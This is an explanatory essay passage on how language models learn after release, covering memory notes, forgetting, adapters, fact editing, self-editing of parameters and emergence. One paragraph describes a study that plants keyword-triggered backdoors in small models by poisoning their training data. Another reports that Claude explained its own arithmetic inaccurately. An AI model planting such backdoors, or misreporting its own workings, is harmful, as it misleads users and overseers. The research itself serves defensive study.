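A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of calculation a model can do before producing the next token. The model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then use both numbers from the context to produce 408. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) formally treats such reasoning as repeatedly applying the same next-token function to its own output. The text serves as working memory, so if the software running the model deleted it halfway through, the model would have to start again.

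In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, doubts that longer contexts will make it unnecessary to update parameters after release. Some people hope they will, because a new employee may need six months to become useful and a context could perhaps hold six months of work. But the stored keys and values grow as the context gets longer, and anything a model works out in a session is lost unless developers train it into the parameters. Patel also argues that compressing experience into parameters helps a model generalise.

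Notes in an external file or database at least survive the end of a session. Tablan and colleagues tested such notes on the banking benchmark. In each of its 97 tasks, a model deals with a simulated customer and can search about 700 policy documents. A task counts as solved if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The models attempted every task four times, with their parameters unchanged.

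After each conversation, the model wrote a rule about what to do in similar situations, and it could search these rules in later conversations. In one version of the experiment, the feedback showed only whether the model had succeeded. In another, it also included the correct series of actions after a failure. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No notes | Notes from verdicts | Notes from corrections | The other model's notes |
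|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | Not tested | 39.7 | 31.4 |

Without notes, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once with notes from corrections, and 5 with notes from verdicts. But after solving a task with notes from corrections, it solved it again on the next attempt 65 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent with notes from verdicts.

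One objection is that the notes might simply store the answers, since the same tasks came up four times. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer's words varied, so the model had to recognise when a rule applied, and that one model's notes also helped the other model. The first point is somewhat convincing, but the second is weaker because a list of answers would help another model too.

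The first round of attempts is a better test of whether lessons carry over between tasks. The model tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so for the later tasks it already had rules from many earlier ones. In that round, Mistral Large solved 6 tasks without notes, 5 with notes from verdicts and 9 with notes from corrections. The notes clearly helped when a situation came up again, but there is little sign that lessons from one task helped with another. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. They ran each version only once, with feedback that was always correct, and they work for the company that sells the memory system.

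### Two definitions of learning

If learning means a change in parameters, none of these models learned anything from their contexts or notes. This definition is clear, and it correctly implies that a conversation does not alter the model for other users unless the developer later trains on that conversation. But it also implies that a model that works out an unfamiliar function from ten examples has learned nothing, which is an odd use of the word "learned".

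If learning means a change in behaviour through experience, in-context learning counts. *Nested Learning* (2025) is similarly broad, using the term for any ability of a model to adapt to and learn from its context. On its own, though, the first definition includes too much, because it also covers a pocket calculator, which behaves differently after someone stores a number in its memory. Requiring better results on new cases, as de Wynter does, rules out the calculator. The linear-function experiments meet this requirement, but the banking notes meet it only for new conversations about a familiar task.

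Under the behavioural definition, it was the combination of model and notes that learned. Without its notes, Mistral Large again succeeds in 6.4 per cent of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 benefits from notes it did not write. A company can therefore undo the change by deleting the notes, and has to back them up along with the parameters if it wants to keep the change.

Both definitions describe the same events, so a model can have fixed parameters and still be part of a system that learns. The choice of definition matters most for testing, because tests run before release may not have included months of accumulated notes. Olsson and colleagues similarly say that long contexts make a model's behaviour harder to anticipate.

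## How parameters can change after release

A neural network's parameters can still be changed after release. A checkpoint is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and a training program can keep updating those numbers as the developer did. Most developers leave the parameters alone between versions because changing them has drawbacks.

### Why developers keep released parameters constant

Training on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses abilities it already had. The loss measures predictions only on the text in the current batch. If an update during pretraining improves predictions about chemistry but worsens predictions of French, later batches that contain French produce updates that correct the damage. If the new training text contains no French, the loss doesn't include those errors, so no updates are made to correct them.

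A network with two parameters is enough to show how training on a new task can damage performance on an old one. Suppose the network multiplies its two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. The old task requires the output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), which the parameters (1, 1) give exactly. The new task requires 3 for the inputs (1, 0), but the network outputs 1. Because the second input is zero, w₂ doesn't affect the output, so gradient descent changes only w₁ until the parameters are (3, 1). The network now gets the new task right but outputs 4 on the old one. The parameters (3, −1) would solve both tasks, and gradient descent would have found them if the old example had still been in the training data.

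Adding old examples to later training is called rehearsal. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, measured how much it helps a language model that learns several sets of facts in turn. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3 per cent of what it had learned from the first set, compared with 84.8 per cent when each update included a sample of the earlier material. Even with rehearsal, a model that learned 3,000 facts in sequence recalled only 31.0 per cent of them, while one that trained on them all at once recalled 61.2 per cent. Rehearsal also requires the old data, which a company that downloaded a model rather than training it often doesn't have.

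Liu and colleagues consider the loss of certification a bigger obstacle to updating a released model than computing costs. After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an external approval, all of which apply to one exact file. A small update may leave most behaviour unchanged, but no known method can show this for every context, so a careful operator has to test again.

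A model that learned from its users would also learn from users who wanted to damage it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on poisoned text so that they produced gibberish after a certain keyword. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the parameters of a poisoned model and a clean one, and asked which was which. Astra could read the parameters but not run any code. It was right in all 10 runs when the poisoned text had been present throughout training. When the poisoning came from extra training afterwards, it was right in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword. Running the models might reveal more, but only if a tester happened to try the right words.

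### Fine-tuning, adapters and edited facts

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of texts, such as a hospital's reports. It uses the same gradient descent as before, usually with a low learning rate. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so it produces a new file as large as the original. It can also change a model's character in ways the developer didn't intend, which a later section covers.

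A low-rank adapter is a cheaper option. The training code leaves a parameter table W as it is and learns two narrow tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

A table with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns has 26.2 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have 163,840 entries, or 0.6 per cent as many. The adapter can be kept in a separate file, so one server can combine the same base model with different adapters for different customers. Removing an adapter restores the original model. While an adapter is in use, the model computes with W′, so tests of the model with W don't establish how it will behave.

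Researchers can also edit a single stored fact. ROME, a method from 2022, treats a feed-forward table as a store that the network looks up by vector. When a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, a vector k enters the table, and later layers turn the result, Wk, into a high probability for "Paris". To move the tower to Rome, one first searches for a vector v that would lead the later layers to "Rome". In simplified form, the edit then adds to W a rank-one table like the one in the previous section:

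(v − Wk)kᵀ / |k|²

The new table turns k into v. For any other vector x, the result changes by (k·x)/|k|² times the change in the result for k, where k·x is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers. If k = (1, 2), the result for (1, 0) changes by a fifth as much. An edit about the Eiffel Tower can therefore affect other subjects with similar vectors. The full method uses statistics from ordinary text to limit this effect.

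It is also unclear where in a model new facts should be written. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit particular feed-forward layers, but when Liu and colleagues tried to write new facts into only the early and middle feed-forward layers, the model learned nothing measurable. They suggest that, under their constraints, changing an existing association differs from adding a new one.

Most users encounter changed parameters only when a provider replaces one checkpoint with another. Before releasing the new checkpoint, the provider can train it on a mixture of old and new text, test it, and reject it if something has gone wrong. This avoids many of the problems above, but the model goes out of date between versions.

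### Systems that learn between releases

SEAL, a method MIT researchers presented in 2025, lets a model write its own training material. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which may restate the facts, draw out their implications or specify training settings. A program fine-tunes a low-rank adapter on this text and tests the updated model. In the outer loop, the researchers keep the self-edits that improved the model's test results and train the model to write more like them.

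One test asked questions about a passage that was no longer in the context. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered about 33 per cent correctly before any adaptation, and training on the passage itself hardly helped. With SEAL, accuracy reached 47 per cent, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The rewriting seems to matter, since both kinds of training used the same facts. But Inc. Russia also says that each self-edit takes tens of seconds, and the researchers acknowledge in El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) that repeated self-edits caused catastrophic forgetting.

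Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) describes a network whose parts learn at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward parameters stop changing when training ends. The experimental model, Hope, adds blocks between these extremes, some of which update their parameters after a short stretch of text and others after a longer one. Hope predicted text better than ordinary transformers of similar size, but the models tested had at most 1.3 billion parameters. The results are evidence that the design works for processing text, but little evidence about whether a model could accumulate months of experience without losing older skills.

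In-Cell Learning, the method of Liu and colleagues, addresses the problem of certification. Many released models store each parameter in 4 bits, which means rounding it to one of 16 values. Suppose the neighbouring values are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The file then contains 0.03 for every original number between 0.025 and 0.035. The method uses this gap. It can move the parameter to 0.033 while the model runs, and rounding still gives 0.03, so the released file can be recovered exactly. The value in use is

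a + M tanh(st)

Here a is the stored value, M is how far the parameter can move from it, s is a constant and t is the variable that training adjusts. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so training can't push the parameter out of its interval.

On published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, this method wrote 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts into the models. In two runs, an 8-billion-parameter model learned six tasks in sequence with rehearsal and kept at least 92.8 per cent of its original performance on every earlier task. But the model became worse at learning. In one run, it initially learned 76 per cent of the first task's material but only 38 per cent of the last task's. The gaps also fill up, and to restore the room, an operator has to round the parameters again, which produces a new file. Writing also had side effects. Over a full cycle, scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday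 reasoning, fell by 13.7 points.

The original parameter file stays unchanged, but the model in use computes with the file plus the update, so its behaviour differs. Liu and colleagues don't claim that earlier tests still apply. The operator can restore the original model exactly, and each parameter can change only by a limited amount.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, went further in putting frequent updates into a product. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), it describes training its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether users accept the suggestions. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

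0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's Tab model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25 per cent. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28 per cent more often. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next update took about two hours. Each user still used a fixed checkpoint at any moment, but a new one could replace it the same day. This works well for Tab because feedback arrives within seconds. Acceptance is a cruder measure of a legal or medical answer, whose faults the user may not notice for months.

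No leading general assistant appears to have updated its parameters continuously as of late 2026. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) described language models in November as trained once and then frozen. In September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, both as new models. No provider had claimed to run a general assistant that learned continuously from its conversations, but providers don't announce every change, so outsiders can't rule out smaller, more frequent updates.

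### Language models as editors of parameters

In all the systems above, gradient descent computes the new parameter values. In November 2026, two groups reported edits that a language model had worked out instead. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published the first report, a blog post on what they call weight-space programming, on 2 November, according to Hindustan Times. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to the roughly 800 million parameters of Qwen3.5-0.8B and asked it to improve that model's mathematics.

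The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Astra edited Qwen's parameters in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. In 85 of 96 initial answers, Qwen repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could write Python code, examine the parameters and run practice problems in up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to feed-forward layers 15 and 19, which were adding to the model's vectors along a particular direction, and weakened their output in that direction. The edit changed 131,072 parameters, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

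| Measure, per cent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics) | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the length limit | 93 | 33.1 |

The last row explains most of the improvement. Before the edit, only about 7 per cent of the answers to MATH-500 finished, so the score could hardly have been much higher. Afterwards about 67 per cent finished, and the score rose by less than the share of finished answers. Qwen could already solve many of these problems, and the edit let it finish its answers. When Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops, the MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent. Ordinary algebra mistakes probably have many causes, which changing one direction can't remove.

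Astra is far larger than Qwen, so the experiment didn't show that a model could improve itself. Fan and colleagues tested self-improvement with Qwen3.5-27B. In each session, the model received its marked answers to practice problems. It could run code on a copy of its parameters, read its internal vectors and compare the edited copy with the original, but the software blocked gradients. The copy doing the editing stayed unchanged, so the model was not altering the computation producing its own next token.

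One edit illustrates the method. The model averaged its internal vectors at layer 8 over 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of tokens. It took the direction u from the first average to the second, scaled to length 1, and reduced what the layer wrote along it by 5 per cent:

W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

If the direction u is (0.6, 0.8) and the layer's output before the edit is (4, 3), the part of the output along u is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The edit reduces this part by 5 per cent, to 4.56, and leaves the part at right angles to u unchanged. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

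In a second series of eight sessions, the software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. Two of the submitted edits performed significantly better than the original, by 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points. The best edit raised a single setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer, which again reduced the number of answers that ran out of tokens.

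Each of the eight sessions in Fan and colleagues' study started from the original parameters, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Scores rose over the sessions, and Fan and colleagues write that the model keeps getting better. But the scores come from separate attempts, so they don't show that an improved model is better at making the next improvement. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) and *Self-WSP* (2026) test a loop in which the edited model proposes the next edit.

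The team also damaged a copy of the model by filling eight rows of one table with large random numbers. The copy then solved none of the test problems. The 27-billion-parameter model found the table, because its largest entry was 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other tables. This brought accuracy back to 33.0 per cent, against 58.5 for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged table would have brought it to 55.0 per cent, so the other 19 changes did harm. Smaller models did much worse at both tasks:

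| Parameters | Accuracy before and after editing itself | Damaged copy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | No edit | No edit |
| 4 billion | Edits withdrawn | 0 and 0 |
| 9 billion | 47.5 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 27 billion (first series) | 57.2 and 58.3 | 0 and 33.0 |

The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models mostly added random noise to their parameters. The table is weak evidence for a general rule about size, because it reports individual sessions and even the largest model withdrew its edit in an earlier one.

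### What other teams could repeat

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated other parts of the MIT work in three days. Takehi and colleagues had also asked Astra to write, without tools, all 20,486 parameters of a network that plays the video game Breakout, and the network scored 517. In the repeat runs, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits, however, averaged 50 per cent accuracy, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82 per cent. The researchers conclude that Astra does well when it can think of a program and then translate it into parameters.

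They didn't repeat the edit to Qwen, but they cite a critic, Curtis Pyke, who found that the edit's gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. This is plausible, since changing how the code draws tokens can also break a loop. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several models on 42 tasks of this kind. The best models could read small networks and write control programs into them, but could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

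It is also unclear how much such edits depend on understanding. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find a useful edit by trying many and keeping what works. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the language model with a fixed procedure that also uses only forward passes, and applies it to models up to and beyond 27 billion parameters. Whether search or understanding produced the edit matters little to someone who wants a better model, but it matters more for predicting whether the method will work on faults that are harder to find than endless repetition.

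### Parameter updates or longer contexts

Researchers disagree about whether useful assistants will need continual parameter updates. Dwarkesh Patel's arguments about memory and generalisation, described in the previous section, are reasons to think they will. Fan and colleagues add that an edit needs no extra computation or memory per answer, whereas a model has to process or store a long context every time it uses one. Those who expect contexts to suffice can point out that a context takes effect at once, applies to one user, can be deleted and leaves the tested checkpoint unchanged.

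For simple tasks, editing a model's parameters and putting examples in its prompt may have much the same effect. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), frontier models edited the parameters of weaker models to make them perform tasks that examples in a prompt can also teach. Most of the edits wrote the same internal vector into the parameters that such examples produce. But the edits worked across different wordings of a request only when the editing model knew in advance that the test would include those wordings. Teaching through the prompt therefore seems safer when requests vary and the lesson is short.

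The disagreement is about lessons that are hard to write down. A refund policy fits easily into a context, but it can take long experience to recognise which customers' complaints signal a fault in the product. If models can turn such experience into useful notes, longer contexts and better search may be enough. The banking tests give some reason for doubt, since even the best models failed most of the tasks when given the relevant documents. Current methods of continual training also have serious problems, such as the forgetting in SEAL and the declining ability to learn in In-Cell Learning.

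Replacing the model frequently may be a workable compromise. A provider could collect experience for a day or a week, train on it together with older material, test the new checkpoint and then release it. Cursor's updates show that this cycle can be short when feedback is quick. It would work better for lessons that apply to everyone than for one company's habits. The provider would have to keep those habits in a separate context or adapter so that they don't affect other customers.

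## Planned, selected and emergent: what the words mean

A language model's behaviour can be partly planned and partly emergent. Anthropic chose Claude's training text and the kind of assistant it wanted, but Claude acquired its own strategies in training, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

Asking whether a model's behaviour is planned or emergent mixes up three questions that need separate answers: what the developers intended, why training kept the mechanism behind the behaviour, and how the behaviour relates to the model's parts or to smaller models.

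### Plans by developers and planning inside models

Planned behaviour is behaviour that the developers described in advance and that the model shows because they trained towards it. A developer may correctly predict that a model trained on internet forums will sometimes swear, but the prediction doesn't make the swearing planned. Politeness isn't planned either if the training meant to produce it had no effect and the model is polite only because most of its corpus was.

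Developers specify the objective a model is trained on but not how the model meets it, so they can plan a behaviour such as correct addition without planning the mechanism behind it.

Researchers also use "planning" for something that may happen inside a model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with improvisation, using the example of a rhyming couplet. A model that improvises generates the second line word by word and chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. To count as planning, the model must represent the last word internally before reaching it, and that representation must affect the words leading up to it. A model can plan in this sense even if its developers did not intend it to.

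### Functions and by-products

A behaviour is selected if training kept or strengthened its mechanism because that mechanism lowered the loss or raised the reward, whether or not anyone foresaw the behaviour. The idea comes from the philosophy of biology, which has to explain why a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, although it does both. Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. Animals have hearts because pumping blood, not the noise, kept their ancestors alive. Similarly, the induction heads described earlier are probably there because copying repeated text lowered the loss.

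Wright's definition is too broad. Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 with the example of a leaking gas hose that knocks out the scientist who would have repaired it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but knocking people out isn't its function. A similar case arises in neural networks with a common design, where a unit in a feed-forward layer outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the input is negative for every training text, the slopes for the unit's parameters are all zero, so plain gradient descent never changes them. The unit's zero output keeps the unit as it is, but does nothing to improve the predictions. Requiring that the mechanism lowered the loss or raised the reward excludes this case.

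In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argued that a thing has a "proper function" if it descends, through copying, from earlier things that did the same job, and exists partly because they did it. This explains why a heart that can't pump is still for pumping, and is therefore defective. Gradient descent fits this account loosely, because it repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters instead of making new sets by copying old ones. The account fits better after training, when a company copies a checkpoint to thousands of servers because it passed certain tests.

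Accounts of artefacts often define function by the maker's intentions instead. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it to be, even if nobody has used it yet. On this view, an attention head that no one intended has no function, however much the model depends on it. Whether a part is "planned" depends on the designer's intentions, and whether it is "selected" on the history of its effects, so a part can be one without being the other.

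A by-product is behaviour that results from training although it did not itself lower the loss or raise the reward. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, illustrated the idea of a by-product with a church in Venice. Putting a dome on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches. Artists filled these with mosaics so well suited to the shape that a visitor might think the architect had wanted the triangles. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of the same mistake in looking for a purpose behind every trait.

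A mechanism can be selected for one effect and have others as by-products, as with the pumping and the noise. If a by-product starts to lower the loss, further training may strengthen it.

### How far gradient descent resembles natural selection

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training with evolution because simple rules have produced intricate mechanisms in both. Both processes keep what works, regardless of how it works, and neither has foresight. A training update uses the slopes at the current parameter values, and those slopes contain no information about what a half-formed mechanism could become after another 10,000 updates.

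Gradient descent also differs from evolution in large ways. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and selection then acts on the results, whereas backpropagation computes which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss before any of them change. Evolution works on populations, while a pretraining run usually updates a single set of parameters. Developers choose the loss and the text and can stop the run, but nobody chose reproduction as the target of evolution. Arguments from evolution that depend on random variation or competing individuals therefore don't apply to gradient descent, though they may apply when developers train several versions and keep the best.

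As in biology, a trait's presence in a trained network doesn't prove that it helps. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the researcher Naomi Saphra describes image-classification networks in which some units respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these units from forming during training, even though the units look essential. Saphra suggests that such a feature may be vestigial, meaning that it developed early and no longer matters. Disabling a part after training can also give a misleading picture of its importance, because the damage may come from its connections to the rest of the network.

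Calling a mechanism "selected" is therefore usually an inference. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that research on the internals of neural networks has mostly described which mechanisms they learn, and much less often how and why those mechanisms form.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, found a way to test one such inference. The vectors at a given position often contain information that helps with later tokens. Training may have strengthened that information because it helps later, which they call pre-caching. Or the network may need the information for the next token anyway, and it happens to be useful again later, which they call breadcrumbs. They blocked the errors that attention normally carries back from later predictions, so that training could no longer favour a calculation at one position because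 it helped at another.

They first tried this on an artificial task in which the network received a series of numbers and had to output, at each position, the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. Calculating each sine when its number arrives is easiest, although that sine isn't needed until later. The normally trained network did this and reached an error of 0.0074. The network trained with the later errors blocked had an error of 1.26, the same as always answering zero. In this task, the early calculation was clearly selected for its later use.

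On ordinary text, blocking the errors made much less difference to a small model like GPT-2. Most of what helped it predict later tokens was apparently a by-product of predicting the next one. The difference grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B.

### Three senses of "emergent"

Writers on language models use "emergent" in at least three senses:

- **Not trained for explicitly.** The ability appears although nobody set it as a task of its own.
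- **Not predictable from smaller models.** Extrapolating from smaller models would have missed it, for instance because accuracy jumps at a certain size.
- **Describable at a higher level.** A few new variables describe the behaviour well enough that one can ignore most of the detail underneath.

An ability can fit one of these definitions without fitting another, though Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, treats competing definitions like these as aspects of a single phenomenon. A model might learn to translate without separate translation training, with a success rate that is easy to predict from smaller models. A developer might explicitly train several models to add three-digit numbers and find that only the largest suddenly succeeds. And the way a small network does a task might have a simple higher-level description, even though the network was trained only on that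 task.

"Not trained for explicitly" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, since predicting text that contains sums already trains a model on addition.

In *Emergence*, a survey that starts from physics, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and its parts don't. Gold is shiny, for example, but a gold atom isn't. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. By his definition, almost every ability of a language model is emergent, since no single parameter can translate French. But no single instruction in a sorting program can sort a list either, so the definition does little to distinguish language models from conventional software.

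Havlík argues that each unit in a network does simple arithmetic, yet nobody can deduce the abilities of the whole from the activity of the units. That is true in practice, but it mainly describes what people can't do and doesn't identify the higher-level variables that would predict those abilities better.

### What complexity science requires

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a claim of emergence requires a coarser, shorter description of the system that still predicts what it does, so that the underlying details can be ignored. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows from a few bulk quantities, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explain a behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations.

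Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and apply the term when at least some of them hold:

- **Scaling.** Adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation, which has a simpler description.
- **Criticality.** The system reorganises rapidly as some quantity changes, like water freezing as the temperature falls.
- **Compression.** The system itself uses compressed representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
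- **Novel bases.** The system develops a small "alphabet" of building blocks in which it encodes regularities.
- **Generalisation.** Abilities acquired on one task also help with others.

They also contrast two routes to emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple, nearly identical parts produce complex structure by following simple rules. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms bond, and this property was neither designed nor selected for. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model extracts structure from a complicated environment, so its complexity may have come from the data. Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence, but someone has to identify both the local mechanism and the large-scale property it produces. Their examples include flocking, in which birds that follow simple rules about their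 neighbours avoid obstacles as a group.

In their view, most claims about language models fail this test because they rest on evidence from outputs alone. A jump in benchmark scores doesn't show that the network has reorganised itself. A conventional program may also do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop, and nobody calls the result emergent. The comparison with freezing is weak too, because temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model includes billions of interdependent parameters and a vast amount of text.

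Claims about untrained abilities are hard to verify because researchers seldom know what was in the training text. A model that seems to have such an ability may have memorised similar examples or be using a shortcut. Language might also contain so much information about the world that a model could fit each detail separately, without forming any simpler description. Krakauer and colleagues think "learning" and "compression" describe most of the findings adequately.

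Krakauer and colleagues do accept some candidates for emergence. A transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello appeared to form an internal representation of the board, although later work suggested that this was a large collection of separate rules of thumb. In another study, co-written by Saphra, a language model's loss fell suddenly as it acquired an internal syntactic structure. She says that the model's grasp of difficult grammar improved immediately afterwards. Even these cases would be emergent capabilities rather than emergent intelligence, a term Krakauer and colleagues reserve for solving many kinds of problem with a few adaptable ideas.

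The best reply accepts their definition and tries to supply the variables. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) do this in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, although they don't present it as a reply. They trained a small network to compress the internal vectors a language model has produced so far into 128 numbers, and a second network to predict the next 128 numbers from the current ones. Predictions were more accurate for this summary than for the raw vectors or several standard compressions of them. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B worked on mathematics problems, the summary moved between recognisable phases, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking a result. Pushing the model towards a chosen state changed its reasoning accordingly.

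The prediction test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the compressing network was trained to make its summaries predictable, and any summary that changes slowly will score well. The steering results are better evidence that the 128 numbers capture something the model uses. The details left out of the summary still matter, though, because the summary sometimes has to be refreshed from the full vectors.

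Krakauer and colleagues also write that one would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. This is harder to accept, because evolution shaped the birds in a flock, and flocking is on their own list of emergent phenomena. If selection doesn't rule out emergence in a flock, training can't rule it out in a network merely because training is a form of selection. Their objection to arguing from benchmark scores alone is much stronger.

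### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how, they built an approximate copy of the model whose feed-forward layers consist of 30 million "features", most of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They followed the effects of features on one another, then altered the same features in the real model to check. The main steps were as follows:

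1. At "it", features for the sound of the line's ending become active.
2. At the line break, these activate features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit".
3. During the second line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which make "like" more probable.
4. At the end of the line, they raise the probability of "rabbit" itself.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that it always operates. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

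In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal vectors over lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the averages at a single position. In one example, the second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words before the rhyme also changed, which fits planning better than improvisation. Maar and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is universal.

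In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Up to 63 per cent of Gemma-3-27B's outputs switched to the new rhyme, but almost none of Qwen3-32B's or Llama-3.1-70B's did, because these models kept drawing on the last word of the first line. Drawing on "fright" while generating the next line can steer a model towards a rhyme even if it hasn't chosen a particular word, so this is weaker evidence of planning than the "rabbit" features.

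The unused information at the line break may well be a by-product. Ma and Rui point out that attention may simply collect it there. It might still serve some purpose other than rhyme, which their experiment would not have detected.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, two routes run in parallel:

1. One route works with rough sizes. It combines "about 36" with "about 60" and arrives at "about 92".
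2. The other works with last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. Later features combine the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes ends at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995. These cases support the view that training selected the mechanism, because it lowers the loss on many kinds of text.

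When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add by a different process. Training therefore probably selected for the usual explanation, because it matches what people write. The explanation's inaccuracy about the model's own calculation looks like a by-product.

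### Addition by trigonometry

The clearest case is an older one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do addition on a clock face with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The model soon memorised the 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

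The network had learned to add angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees.

1. The input vectors supply the cosine and sine of each angle: 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine them using cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, which belong to 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.
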